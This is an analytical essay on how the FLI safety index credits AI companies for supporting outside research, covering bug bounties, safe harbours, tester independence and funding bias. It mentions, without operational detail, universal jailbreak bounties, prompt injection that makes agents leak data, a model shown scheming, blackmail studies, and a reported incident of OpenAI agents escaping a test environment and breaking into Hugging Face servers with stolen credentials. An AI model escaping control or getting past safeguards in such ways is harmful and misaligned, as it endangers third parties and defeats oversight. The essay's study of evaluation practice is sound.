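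Companies may also have unstated reasons for withholding access. In *Labs should give deeper model access to independent safety researchers*, Stein-Perlman suggests that a company doesn't want headlines about researchers getting its model to do something scary. He also mentions a theory that companies withhold access so that safety researchers have to join them to get it, but he doubts that this matters much. Greenblatt's project is some evidence against the headlines explanation, since Anthropic helped him show its own model scheming. But it was one project, and Anthropic's staff took part in it.

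Safeguards have lately become another obstacle to outside research. One commenter on the June 2026 post wrote that filters against cyberattacks had been a huge problem for their group's research on controlling AI systems, and another that Claude Fable blocked ordinary questions about training small models. A third reported doing similar work all day without trouble. OpenAI and Anthropic both let vetted organisations apply to use their models for cybersecurity work, but a commenter who knew of these programmes had seen no equivalent for research on AI itself. An exemption for AI research would be a much smaller burden on a company than employee-level access, and a rater could easily check whether it existed.

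Security concerns don't fully explain who gets access, either. When Anthropic first shared its Mythos model with selected organisations, it chose those whose software was critical to large numbers of people. The post's author had expected good security to matter most for outside groups seeking access, but concluded that even a safety organisation with the best security in the world would not have been chosen.

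## Do bug bounties count as support for safety research?

The FLI Index counts bug bounties under Risk Assessment, not as support for outside research. The Future of Life Institute doesn't explain this choice, but it gives different reasons for the two indicators. It wants companies to support outside research because of what researchers lack, and to run bounties because outsiders may find a flaw before somebody exploits it. Unlike a grant, which helps the field, a bounty mainly helps a company check its own product.

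### What the indicator asks for

The bounty indicator is mainly about how models behave, and conventional software bugs matter less. Under it, a company should reward or formally recognise outsiders who report jailbreaks, extract private data from a model or manipulate it in other ways. The Future of Life Institute collects evidence on which flaws qualify, what the company pays, how it responds to reports and handles disclosure, and whether its rules and results are public. The institute sets no minimum for any of these.

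Many AI companies would do badly by this standard. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws. Only 18% explicitly mentioned AI risks in their policies. Companies usually accepted reports of model extraction (90%), in which an attacker copies a model by studying its answers, but seldom accepted reports of jailbreaks (27%).

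One reason may be that a jailbreak is hard to fix. A programmer can often close a security hole by changing a few lines of code, but a model that has learned to give dangerous answers may give them in response to thousands of different prompts.

### What the companies pay for

Five of the nine companies in the July 2026 sheet have a bounty programme. The institute found none at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

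| Company | July 2026 sheet | What the company's own pages add |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Private; up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak on harmful biological questions | A security bounty with public rules, which excludes jailbreaks |
| OpenAI | $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 on five biology questions | Now ongoing, with a $50,000 reward; a public bounty for other AI risks |
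| Google | Open; up to $20,000 for security and abuse problems in its AI products | Older criteria that exclude harmful answers already available online |
| Meta | Open; up to $30,000 for privacy or security problems | Apparently up to $130,000 for the worst leaks of user data |
| xAI | Up to $20,000 for security flaws; model behaviour excluded | An e-mail address for jailbreaks and other safety problems |

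OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required a universal jailbreak, which is one method that defeats a model's safeguards across many questions. Participants had to find a single prompt that got the model to answer all five of the programme's questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. The Future of Life Institute described the programme as public, although participants needed an invitation or a successful application. On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme private and ongoing, doubled the reward and extended it to GPT-5.6 and later models.

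The sheet omits another OpenAI programme that fits the indicator fairly well, so a reviewer who relied on the sheet would know only about the more secretive biology bounty. OpenAI launched a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March, ten weeks before the institute stopped collecting evidence. It pays for reports of attacks such as hidden text that hijacks another person's AI agent and makes it leak their data, provided the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope. Anyone can read the rules, though SecurityWeek reports a maximum reward of $7,500, far less than the biology bounty offers.

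Anthropic has raised its top reward for universal jailbreaks several times. It offered $15,000 in 2024 and raised this to $25,000 in 2025 (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). The reward later rose to $35,000, which may mean that such jailbreaks have become harder to find. Under its separate security bounty, Anthropic asks people to email any jailbreaks they find but promises no payment.

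Google pays most for "rogue actions", in which an attacker gets an AI product to do something harmful. It also multiplies the reward by 0.8 to 1.2, depending on the quality of the report. Under its earlier criteria, Google (2023) did not pay for harmful answers that people could already find online, and OpenAI's public programme has a similar exclusion. These exclusions seem reasonable, since such answers add little to what a criminal can already do.

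xAI's programme barely fits the indicator, because it pays only for conventional security flaws. On its own page, xAI directs reports of jailbreaks to its AI safety team and lists rewards only for security problems.

### Do Meta's bounties cover catastrophic risk?

In its summary, the Future of Life Institute lists "Bug bounties cover catastrophic risk factors" as one of Meta's two progress highlights. The institute's own grading sheet contradicts this, describing Meta's programme as one for privacy and security problems, such as extracting a model's training data.

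Meta's pages are consistent with the sheet. Meta's *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025) invites reports of privacy or security problems in its language models, and Meta's current page describes the scope in nearly the same words. Neither page mentions biological weapons, loss of control or any other catastrophic risk. A security flaw could in principle contribute to a catastrophe, but by that standard xAI's programme would qualify too.

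The highlight is therefore probably a mistake. Anthropic and OpenAI do pay people to look for ways around their biological safeguards, but the institute doesn't list this among the highlights for either company. If the claim about Meta came from a reviewer, it may also have helped raise Meta's grade in Risk Assessment, a D+, though readers can't check this.

The $30,000 maximum in Meta's entry also looks too low. Meta's *Payout guidelines* list a reward of up to $130,000 for access to private user content. That reward is in the same group as "prompt smuggling", so the group appears to be for AI products. Prompt smuggling earns at most $5,000. If this reading is right, Meta's maximum reward for an attack that exposes users' data is 26 times its maximum for one that only slips instructions past the model.

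### Paid testers or supported researchers?

The best argument for crediting bounties is that they get many outsiders to test safeguards, and some find ways past them. In February 2025, Anthropic challenged the public to make Claude give dangerous answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people took part over a week. Four teams shared $55,000, and one of them passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic thus learned that its new safeguard could fail from testers it might never have thought of hiring.

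Bounties can also let outsiders test what they couldn't otherwise access. Participants in Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 programmes, for example, tested safeguards before the company released them. Finding a jailbreak doesn't require a doctorate or a university post, so an open challenge can reach people whom a grant committee would overlook.

But the company pays bounty hunters only if they succeed, whereas a researcher with a grant gets paid even if the experiment finds nothing. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes an earlier test in which 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype, or about 16 hours each. The $55,000 that Anthropic paid in February 2025 is less than the estimated stipend for one of its fellows.

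The company also chooses what participants investigate. In the prototype test, participants got a list of ten forbidden questions and had to make the model answer all of them in detail. That is a good way to test whether one safeguard works, but it leaves no room for participants who think the safeguard addresses the wrong danger, or who would rather study why jailbreaks work at all.

Participants have limited control over their findings. Anyone who reports a flaw to Anthropic's security bounty gives the company full rights to use the report and share it with others. Meta reserves the right to publish reports. Both companies can use the researcher's work freely, though they don't necessarily own it legally.

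Secrecy is a more serious problem in the biology programmes. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Anthropic's participants may reveal only that the programme exists and that they took part. There is good reason to keep a working method for getting weapons advice secret, but under these terms a participant who found the safeguards easy to defeat could not warn the public, even without explaining the method.

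Other bounties restrict publication less. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google lets researchers decide when to disclose a flaw, although it expects advance notice and may withhold the reward if disclosure puts users in immediate danger. In its *Terms & conditions*, Meta asks researchers to give it reasonable time to investigate and deal with a problem before they disclose it. The strictest terms therefore apply to the bounties most closely related to catastrophic risk, where outside researchers could add the most to public knowledge.

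The institute seems to have placed the programmes in its sheet correctly. They deserve credit as tests of a company's safeguards, but most would need very different terms to count as support for research. A company could bring its programme somewhat closer to that by letting participants publish a general account of their results once it has fixed the problem. Anthropic has usefully published some overall results itself, but the participants didn't control what the public learned.

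### A promise not to sue or ban

Many researchers test models without joining a bounty, and this often violates the company's terms of service, which may forbid jailbreaks even when the researcher intends to report them. The company could then close the researcher's account or, in theory, sue.

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who act in good faith. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, called on AI companies to adopt one. They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, for example, repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing work.

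Part of the paper's evidence comes from informal conversations with colleagues, a sample it acknowledges is skewed because it leaves out people who never started such research for fear of the consequences. These conversations therefore can't show how common the problem is, and they may miss the people the rules deterred most.

Longpre and colleagues propose two separate promises. Under the first, a legal safe harbour, a company wouldn't sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules, for instance by reporting a flaw promptly and usually keeping the details confidential for 90 days. In the United States, this would remove the threat of civil claims under laws against hacking and bypassing digital locks, but not the threat of criminal prosecution.

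Under a *technical* safe harbour, the company would also try not to suspend researchers' accounts. This is harder, because a criminal can claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits could vet researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, a company could keep control of access but give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

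The value of the legal promise depends heavily on who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved that decision for themselves, so a researcher who embarrassed either company had to trust it to be fair. Longpre and colleagues considered this the most important thing to change, but neither company has changed it. Anthropic's security policy of May 2026 still makes protection depend on its "sole determination", and Meta still decides at its "sole discretion".

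Both promises are also mainly about security research. Anthropic's policy excludes jailbreaks, so someone studying them can't safely rely on its protection. In 2024, after reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and to academic research on model safety. Longpre and colleagues still found the scope somewhat unclear, but the change shows that a company can widen its promise quickly when outsiders ask.

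In January 2026, HackerOne, which hosts bounty programmes for many companies, published a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research that companies can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). CyberScoop reported that the text builds on a US Justice Department decision not to seek criminal charges against good-faith security researchers, and also covers AI safety and unintended behaviour.

Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour clause in 67% of the disclosure policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18% of those that didn't. But a clause may protect only conventional security work, so we can't tell from these figures how many companies protect people who study jailbreaks.

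A legal safe harbour costs a company almost nothing, because the company gives up only the right to sue people it would probably never have sued. A technical safe harbour costs more, since staff have to check applications and hear appeals, but it is still cheap compared with a grant programme. A rater who wants to measure how much a company sacrifices for safety should therefore give a safe harbour little credit.

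A good safe harbour lets researchers choose their own questions without needing the company to like their proposal, and it protects the company's critics as much as its friends. Researchers therefore have more reason to value it than a $50,000 bounty, and in these respects it is closer to support for outside research. The FLI definition of support seems loose enough to include it.

Credit for a safe harbour should depend on its terms. A broad one covers research on model behaviour as well as security, protects researchers' accounts as well as the researchers themselves, and lets someone other than the company judge good faith. These terms are easy to check in a published policy. In its bounty evidence, the Future of Life Institute mentions a safe harbour only for Meta, and doesn't mention that Meta alone decides who qualifies.

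## How independent of the company must outside work be?

In the FLI Index, the Future of Life Institute examines how independent outside testers are from the company when they test a model before its release, but it doesn't examine independence when a company gives researchers grants, fellowships or mentors. A company can therefore earn credit for supporting people whom it selects, supervises and later hires.

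### A test for testers only

The Future of Life Institute assesses the independence of pre-deployment testing on four dimensions, which are roughly whether testers belong to the company (institutional affiliation), choose their own methods (methodological autonomy), can use the model without interference (access autonomy), and can publish what they find (publication freedom).

Money is not one of the four, although the institute does collect evidence on pay. In its 2026 survey, it also asked about each tester's financial ties, governance ties (such as a shared board member) and "material commercial dependency", which means the tester would struggle without the company's business.

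The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 scorecard shows why the institute needed these questions. It listed Microsoft's AI Red Team among the outside testers of GPT-5. Microsoft is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, but OpenAI's entry on independence covered only who could publish and on what terms.

The same testers can also appear under support for outside research, where nobody checks their ties to the company. OpenAI's entry on deep model access in that section cites *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), in which OpenAI describes paying testers and approving their publications. A reviewer could mark OpenAI down in Risk Assessment for paying a tester, then credit it in Existential Safety for giving the same tester access.

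There is a reasonable case for a lighter independence standard for supported research than for pre-release tests, but the institute has no standard for supported research at all. A pre-release test judges the company's product, so the company has an interest in the result. A study of how neural networks store facts may not affect sales whatever it finds. Some support also can't be fully independent, since a fellow who never spoke to the company's staff would miss most of the benefit of having a mentor there.

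### What the companies answered

Question 17 of the survey asks whether the company commissioned "independent" organisations to test its model, defined in brackets as organisations with no financial or governance ties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta answered yes, and Z.ai answered no. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind both pay testers, so they must have read "independent" more loosely than the question defines it.

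Question 18 is about the ties themselves, and only OpenAI and Google DeepMind answered it. The table combines their answers with what the Future of Life Institute recorded about publication.

| Company | Financial ties | Governance and commercial ties | Publishing pre-release results |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None with US CAISI, UK AISI and METR; offers pay to all testers | No governance ties with six testers; no commercial dependency for three of them | Testers need its approval |
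| Google DeepMind | Pays testers | Checks both before it works with a tester, but gives no results | Publishes its own summary |
| Anthropic | Not specified | Not specified | Testers may publish after its review |
| Meta | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

OpenAI lists three organisations as free of every kind of tie: US CAISI, the American government's centre for AI standards and testing; the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI); and METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers could lose control of their systems. It says it has no governance ties with Apollo Research, SecureBio or the cybersecurity tester Irregular, but leaves them off its other two lists. The omission suggests that OpenAI pays them and that they may depend on its business. Gray Swan and FAR.AI, which tried to jailbreak OpenAI's models, are on none of the lists.

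OpenAI's answer is the most detailed, but it depends on a narrow definition of a financial tie. The company gives all its testers, including METR, API credits as needed, and told the institute that neither side considers this a financial incentive. But OpenAI's own account of external testing lists credits as one way it compensates testers. The FLI Index also counts API credits as financial support when a company gives them to outside researchers, so it is hard to see why they wouldn't count as a financial tie in another domain.

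OpenAI's survey answer about the UK AI Security Institute leaves out a financial link. The institute tests OpenAI's models and also runs the Alignment Project, a fund that relies partly on OpenAI's money. That money is for the fund's researchers, not the institute's testers, so OpenAI may be right that no tie affects the tests. Anthropic is in much the same position, since it also backs the Alignment Project and named the institute as its only outside tester.

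Google DeepMind wrote that it checks every tester's independence, including governance and commercial dependency, and that payment never depends on a tester's conclusions. It named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as testers but didn't describe what the checks found for any of them, so readers have to trust the company's judgment of their independence.

Meta's silence about its ties to its outside testers matters most. One tester it named, Scale AI, checked whether the Muse Spark model resisted harmful requests. In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, and Scale's chief executive moved to Meta to lead its AI work. Unless Meta has since sold the stake, this is a clear financial tie of the kind the new question should catch. The institute accurately recorded Meta's ties as "not specified", but a quick search would have turned up the investment.

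### The reviewers' verdict

The reviewers criticized paid testing. In its summary of their views on Risk Assessment, the Future of Life Institute writes that almost no company obtains genuinely independent review. Where outside testing exists, the institute says, its independence is "constrained by developer-offered financial compensation", as at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It faults other companies for disclosing too little about governance ties and freedom to publish.

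This gives companies a reason not to disclose payments. The two that admitted paying testers were criticized by name, while those that left the question blank received a general complaint about disclosure. It's unclear from the grades whether admitting payment lowered a company's grade, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all got a C+ in this domain. The institute also praised OpenAI's external testing elsewhere in the report. Reviewers apparently thought many paid tests were better than few tests, which seems right.

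### The testers' own rules

Outside testers disagree about whether to take money from AI companies. METR refuses it and also can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It is funded by donations, mostly from foundations and individuals, with some from the UK AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office.

METR used to be less strict. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, its founder Elizabeth Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. She gave this as an example of why METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". The later ban removes that particular conflict.

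On its own page, METR acknowledges that it still uses "significant free tokens" from AI companies, meaning free use of their models, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. This weakens OpenAI's description of credits as a mere convenience for testing. If the companies stopped providing tokens, METR would have to pay for them out of its donations or do less work. Losing access to unreleased models would harm its work far more, because donations can't buy that access.

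Apollo Research takes the opposite view on pay. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks companies to pay a fair market price for its work, because it wants evaluation to become a stable industry. It sets some limits:

- It refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome.
- It refuses other grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
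- Staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it.

The rule on grants treats a fee as safer than a gift because a fee buys a defined piece of work at a known price, while a company can make a gift for any reason and expect something vague in return. Under this rule, accepting the kind of grant that earns a company credit for supporting outside research would disqualify Apollo from testing that company's models.

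Apollo's own funding shows how hard it is to define independence. In December 2025, two weeks after it published these rules, the Frontier Model Forum announced that Apollo had received a grant from the AI Safety Fund. Apollo tests models for at least two of the companies that paid into that fund. The grant may well comply with the rule, since the Forum is a separate organisation and philanthropists also contributed. But some of the money probably came from companies that Apollo evaluates.

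Outside testers may also become more commercially dependent on the companies they test. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated social purpose, and setting up a separate team to sell safety products, starting with tools for monitoring AI agents. AI companies are plausible customers for these tools. A tester that hopes to sell software to a company has another reason to stay on good terms with it, even if the testing and product teams never communicate.

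Refusing companies' money can also leave testers short of staff. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that METR chose not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly because METR had limited capacity and the two organizations were already working on a longer assessment. Barnes wrote that fundraising constrained METR's hiring, especially given the salaries AI companies pay. If raters gave credit only for testers that companies don't pay, companies would have to rely on government institutes and a few donor-funded groups, and some models would probably get less testing.

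Neither approach covers people who move between organisations. Ryan Greenblatt, now at METR, previously worked on Claude as an Anthropic contractor. That experience presumably makes him a better evaluator, and it doesn't show that he favours Anthropic. But to assess affiliation, raters would need to consider former jobs and shareholdings, which Apollo's recusal rule partly covers.

### Permission to publish

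A company that pays nothing can still influence an outsider by controlling what the outsider publishes. For example, according to excerpts OpenAI has released from its agreements with testers, they may use their results for research and education, but only if the use is non-commercial, reveals no confidential information without permission, and has OpenAI's written approval.

Confidential information includes anything a tester discovers by using a model that OpenAI hasn't released. This covers unreleased early snapshots of a model that is now on sale. Testers can repeat the experiment on the public version and publish freely, but that version has all its safeguards, and results from it can't show what OpenAI knew before the launch. In one excerpt, most information stops being confidential after two years, when the model will usually be obsolete.

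OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts. The excerpts don't limit OpenAI to those grounds, so testers depend on its restraint, for which there is some evidence. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published reports after a review, and METR said it made no changes to its conclusions or tone, and no other changes it considered problematic. However, these are the reports that OpenAI approved. If it had blocked one, the tester's confidentiality agreement might have prevented anyone from finding out.

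Google DeepMind gives testers less control over what the public learns from their work. It publishes a high-level summary of their findings and has the final say on what the summary says. In the evidence for December 2025, the Future of Life Institute recorded that testers chose their own methods, but that the company's experts then rated how harmful the model's answers were and wrote the reports.

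Even evaluators who take no money accept limits of this kind. METR's Frontier Risk Report examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a page that reproduces METR's posts, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve the use of non-public evidence. METR could hardly have seen that evidence on other terms. The arrangement also seems better than letting companies approve the whole report, because a company can withhold a document without controlling METR's conclusions.

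Companies can also interfere by watching the tests. A company that records a tester's prompts could train its next model to do well on them. The EU's Code of Practice says that companies should not undermine a test by storing or analysing its inputs and outputs without the tester's permission. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it keeps no such records, while OpenAI offers not to keep them on request, where technically possible.

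### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator investigating a company needs employees who will talk to it. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and at least one dismissal concerned contact with METR. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026).

In July, OpenAI disclosed an incident in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed for the way he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that the company gave him no further details.

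OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It didn't say what the three had disclosed or to whom.

The researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The researchers also wrote that they feared OpenAI's statements about the dismissals would discourage employees from disagreeing openly about safety.

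Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, since an employee can break a genuine rule while doing useful work with an evaluator. A company with trade secrets and security risks also needs some limits on what its staff share. But OpenAI's explanation leaves its remaining employees to guess what they may say to METR. If they tell evaluators less as a result, METR will have less information for its evaluations, however independent its funding is.

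The dismissals came four months after the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for the July edition, so they had no effect on OpenAI's grades. But they suggest a useful addition to the survey, which could cover whether a company has a written rule on what employees may tell an approved evaluator and whether it protects employees who follow the rule.

### The Illinois rule for auditors

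Illinois has written a test of independence into law. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The law requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to have an outside auditor check every year whether they comply with it. Developers must hire an auditor starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later.

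In Illinois, a developer can't hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the audit's result, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. California's and New York's laws require developers only to describe how they use third parties.

The Illinois rule is therefore close to Apollo's policy and more lenient than the FLI reviewers' standard. It would allow the kind of payments that OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe, but would presumably stop Scale AI from auditing Meta while Meta owned a large share of Scale. The prohibition doesn't clearly cover auditors that depend on a developer for business. Even with a fixed fee, an auditor that earned most of its income from one developer would have good reason to avoid upsetting it, because the developer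 could hire another auditor the next year.

The law is stronger on access and publication. The developer must give auditors everything they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes under the law. Auditors' reports must describe their methods and disclose any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving a report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, even if the findings are unfavorable, and send the redacted copy to state officials.

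Auditors check whether a company follows its own framework, not whether the framework is any good, so a company with vague promises could pass an audit even if the auditor is completely independent. A researcher with a small grant and a free choice of topic could ask a more important question.

In the July 2026 sheet, none of the nine companies gets a positive entry for independent review of its own safety evaluations. That indicator covers conflicts of interest and whether the findings are published unredacted. An Illinois audit might not earn full credit on it, because the audit covers a different subject and allows redactions.

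### Does funding change the findings?

The best evidence that sponsors influence research comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. This systematic review, published by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, covered 75 papers, many of which had themselves compared large numbers of studies.

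Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), according to the summaries that Altmetric collects. If 50 of 100 independent studies had favourable results, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would. The effect is moderate, but large enough to mislead a doctor who reads only sponsored studies.

Conclusions also matched the results less often in sponsored studies. The ratio was 0.83, with an interval of 0.70 to 0.98. If conclusions matched the results in 90 of every 100 independent studies, they would match in about 75 of every 100 sponsored ones. This finding is less certain because it comes from only six papers and the interval almost reaches 1, which would mean no difference.

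Lundh and colleagues also found that standard checks for bias, such as whether a trial assigned patients to treatments at random, couldn't explain the pattern. A sponsored trial can pass these checks and still favour the sponsor, for example by comparing a new drug with a weak alternative. A rater therefore can't rule out a sponsor's influence by confirming that the methods look sound.

Sponsor bias may not explain all of the difference, because companies might mainly sponsor trials of products they already have good reason to think will work. The review can't rule this out, since sponsors were not assigned to studies at random.

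Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) reports that a sponsor can affect a study through its framing, design, conduct, analysis, selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions. Most of these have close counterparts in pre-release AI testing. The company decides which risk to test and how much time and access the testers get. In 2025 Google DeepMind's staff analysed the testers' output themselves. Companies also choose which findings go into a system card and how to word them. The medical evidence is therefore a good reason to worry about paid testing.

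Once an AI model is public, other people can repeat many of the tests within days, at little cost and without the patients a drug trial needs. A tester who published an unduly flattering result would therefore risk exposure. This protection doesn't cover tests of unreleased snapshots or helpful-only models, which are the tests that outsiders most need a company's permission to run.

The evidence applies less well to grants for general research. A drug company wants its drug to work, but it is often unclear what result an AI company would prefer. For instance, Anthropic's fellows published their results on models that resort to blackmail, which counts against the idea that sponsors simply suppress bad news. But Anthropic presents itself as the company that takes such dangers seriously, so an alarming result about the whole industry may suit it.

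Studies of technology companies' funding are much less conclusive. In 2021 Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's earlier funding of scientists, and showed that technology company funding was widespread among computer scientists at leading universities. This funding creates an opportunity for influence, but unlike the Cochrane review in medicine, their study didn't show that funded researchers reached different conclusions.

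For grants and fellowships, the greater danger is probably that the company influences which questions get studied. Suppose a company funds work on reading a model's internals but none on whether the company should slow down. Every paper could be accurate, and a comparison like the Cochrane review would show nothing wrong, yet researchers would still know little about whether the company should slow down. The only way to detect this is to look at what the company funds and what it leaves out.

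Disclosure rules help only if somebody enforces them. TranspariMED (2017) noted that many medical journals required researchers to disclose the sponsor's role in a study but often failed to enforce this. The blank answers to question 18 are a similar failure on a small scale.

### Money that passes through an intermediary

A company can reduce its influence over the research it funds by giving money to a fund that somebody else runs. The Alignment Project is the clearest example. OpenAI says its contribution does not affect which projects are funded, and the money arrived too late for the company to shape the call for proposals.

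If a funded researcher embarrasses OpenAI, the company has no obvious way to end that researcher's grant, but it can decline to give again to the fund, having provided about a fifth of the present total. The people who run the fund know this, so they might become slightly less willing to back a project that criticises OpenAI, even if nobody from the company raises the possibility.

There is no evidence that this has happened, and a government body with several other backers can resist such pressure better than a small nonprofit can. But the UK AI Security Institute has a second reason to keep companies happy, because it relies on them for early access to models. Anthropic reportedly withheld a model from the institute in September 2026. A fund whose managers needed only money from its donors would be more independent.

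The AI Safety Fund is a weaker intermediary because the companies' own industry body now runs it. No single company controls the fund, which gives some protection to a researcher who studies one company's models, but less to one whose findings would be inconvenient for all the companies, such as someone arguing for much stricter regulation.

Donors could solve most of the renewal problem by committing several years of funding in advance, with no right to withdraw it because of what researchers find. A fund could also limit the share of its money that comes from any one company. Both measures are easy to describe publicly, so a rater could check them without confidential documents.

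### A lighter test for supported research

A test for supported research would not need to be as strict as one for product testing. A rater could establish who picks the recipients, who picks the question, and what the company can withhold if it dislikes the result. The terms that companies have published already allow a rough comparison:

| Form of help | Who picks the recipient | Who picks the question | What the company can later withhold |
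|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Nobody; anyone can download them | The researcher | Only future models |
| Alignment Project | The fund | The researcher, within the fund's topics | Its next donation to the fund |
| API credits from Anthropic | The company | The researcher, within the company's priorities | Further credits |
| Anthropic fellowship | The company | The fellow and a company mentor, from the mentors' ideas | Further support, or a job |
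| Pre-release testing for OpenAI | The company | The company chooses the risk, and the tester often chooses the method | Approval to publish, access and future work |

The ranking doesn't reflect how useful each form of help is. A fellow with a good mentor may produce more useful research than someone who downloads a model and works alone. Credits leave a researcher fairly free, but $1,000 of them pays for little research. A rater could record independence separately from the size of the help, so that a large programme the company tightly controls doesn't look the same as one that leaves researchers free.

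Fellowships have the most room to improve. Anthropic could keep its mentors and let an outside panel choose some of the fellows, or reserve places for people who bring their own research question. It could also promise in writing that fellows may publish results critical of the company without its approval, except where a paper would reveal a dangerous method. Anthropic would give up little by making this promise if, as seems likely, it rarely wants to stop a fellow from publishing.

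## Should outside help be counted with in-house safety spending?

Raters should probably record outside help next to in-house safety work without adding the two together. A dollar given to a university buys something different from a dollar spent on a company's own safety team, and a single total would hide how much of each a company had bought. Raters couldn't calculate that total today anyway. None of the FLI Index's 37 indicators is a safety budget. Instead, the Future of Life Institute lists a company's help for outsiders beside a count of its own safety publications:

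| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The other four companies have none. The totals depend a lot on the starting year. Google DeepMind is close behind Anthropic because it published 13 items in 2023, but since the start of 2025 it has published 16 and Anthropic has published 28.

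Reviewers have no standard way to compare a company's publications with its support for outside research. If an average safety paper costs a company $500,000 in salaries and computing, OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project would be worth 15 papers, more than half the number the company has published since 2023. At $2 million a paper, it would be worth fewer than four. Nobody outside the companies knows which cost is closer to the real one.

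The two indicators can also overlap. The institute excludes capability research, papers on hallucinations and model cards from its count, but its definition has no rule for papers by company fellows. If a fellow's paper went on Anthropic's list, the same project could earn credit both as the company's own research and as help for outsiders.

### Who pays and who does the research

Government statisticians deal with this problem by separating what an organisation spends on research it performs itself from what it spends on research that others perform. A country's total then covers all the research performed in its economy. This standard method comes from the *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), which contains the international rules for measuring research spending and is published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

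Counting research spending by who performs the research keeps the same money from being counted twice. If a company gives a university $1 million and both report it as research spending, the total is $2 million for $1 million of research. An intermediary can add a third count. OpenAI's $7.5 million goes to a government-run fund and then to researchers, so if all three reported it, the total would be $22.5 million.

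Statisticians can still find out who paid. The OECD's *Government budget allocations for R&D* (2015), a chapter of the manual, describes surveying the organisations that do the research to identify how much of their spending the government funded. The main drawback for a rater is that the answers take time. But a rater who surveyed recipients would not have to rely on company announcements or third-party directories, and a fund with no recipients would get no credit.

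The rule works well for grants. Research that OpenAI funds belongs to the teams that carry it out, and OpenAI appears only as a funder.

Fellowships are harder to classify. Anthropic pays and supervises its fellows, and usually no other institution performs the work. Under the performer rule, most of their work would probably count as Anthropic's own research. If Anthropic paid a university to employ and supervise the same people, it would count as the university's. The estimated $25 million that Anthropic has spent on fellows could therefore move from outside help to in-house spending without any change in the research.

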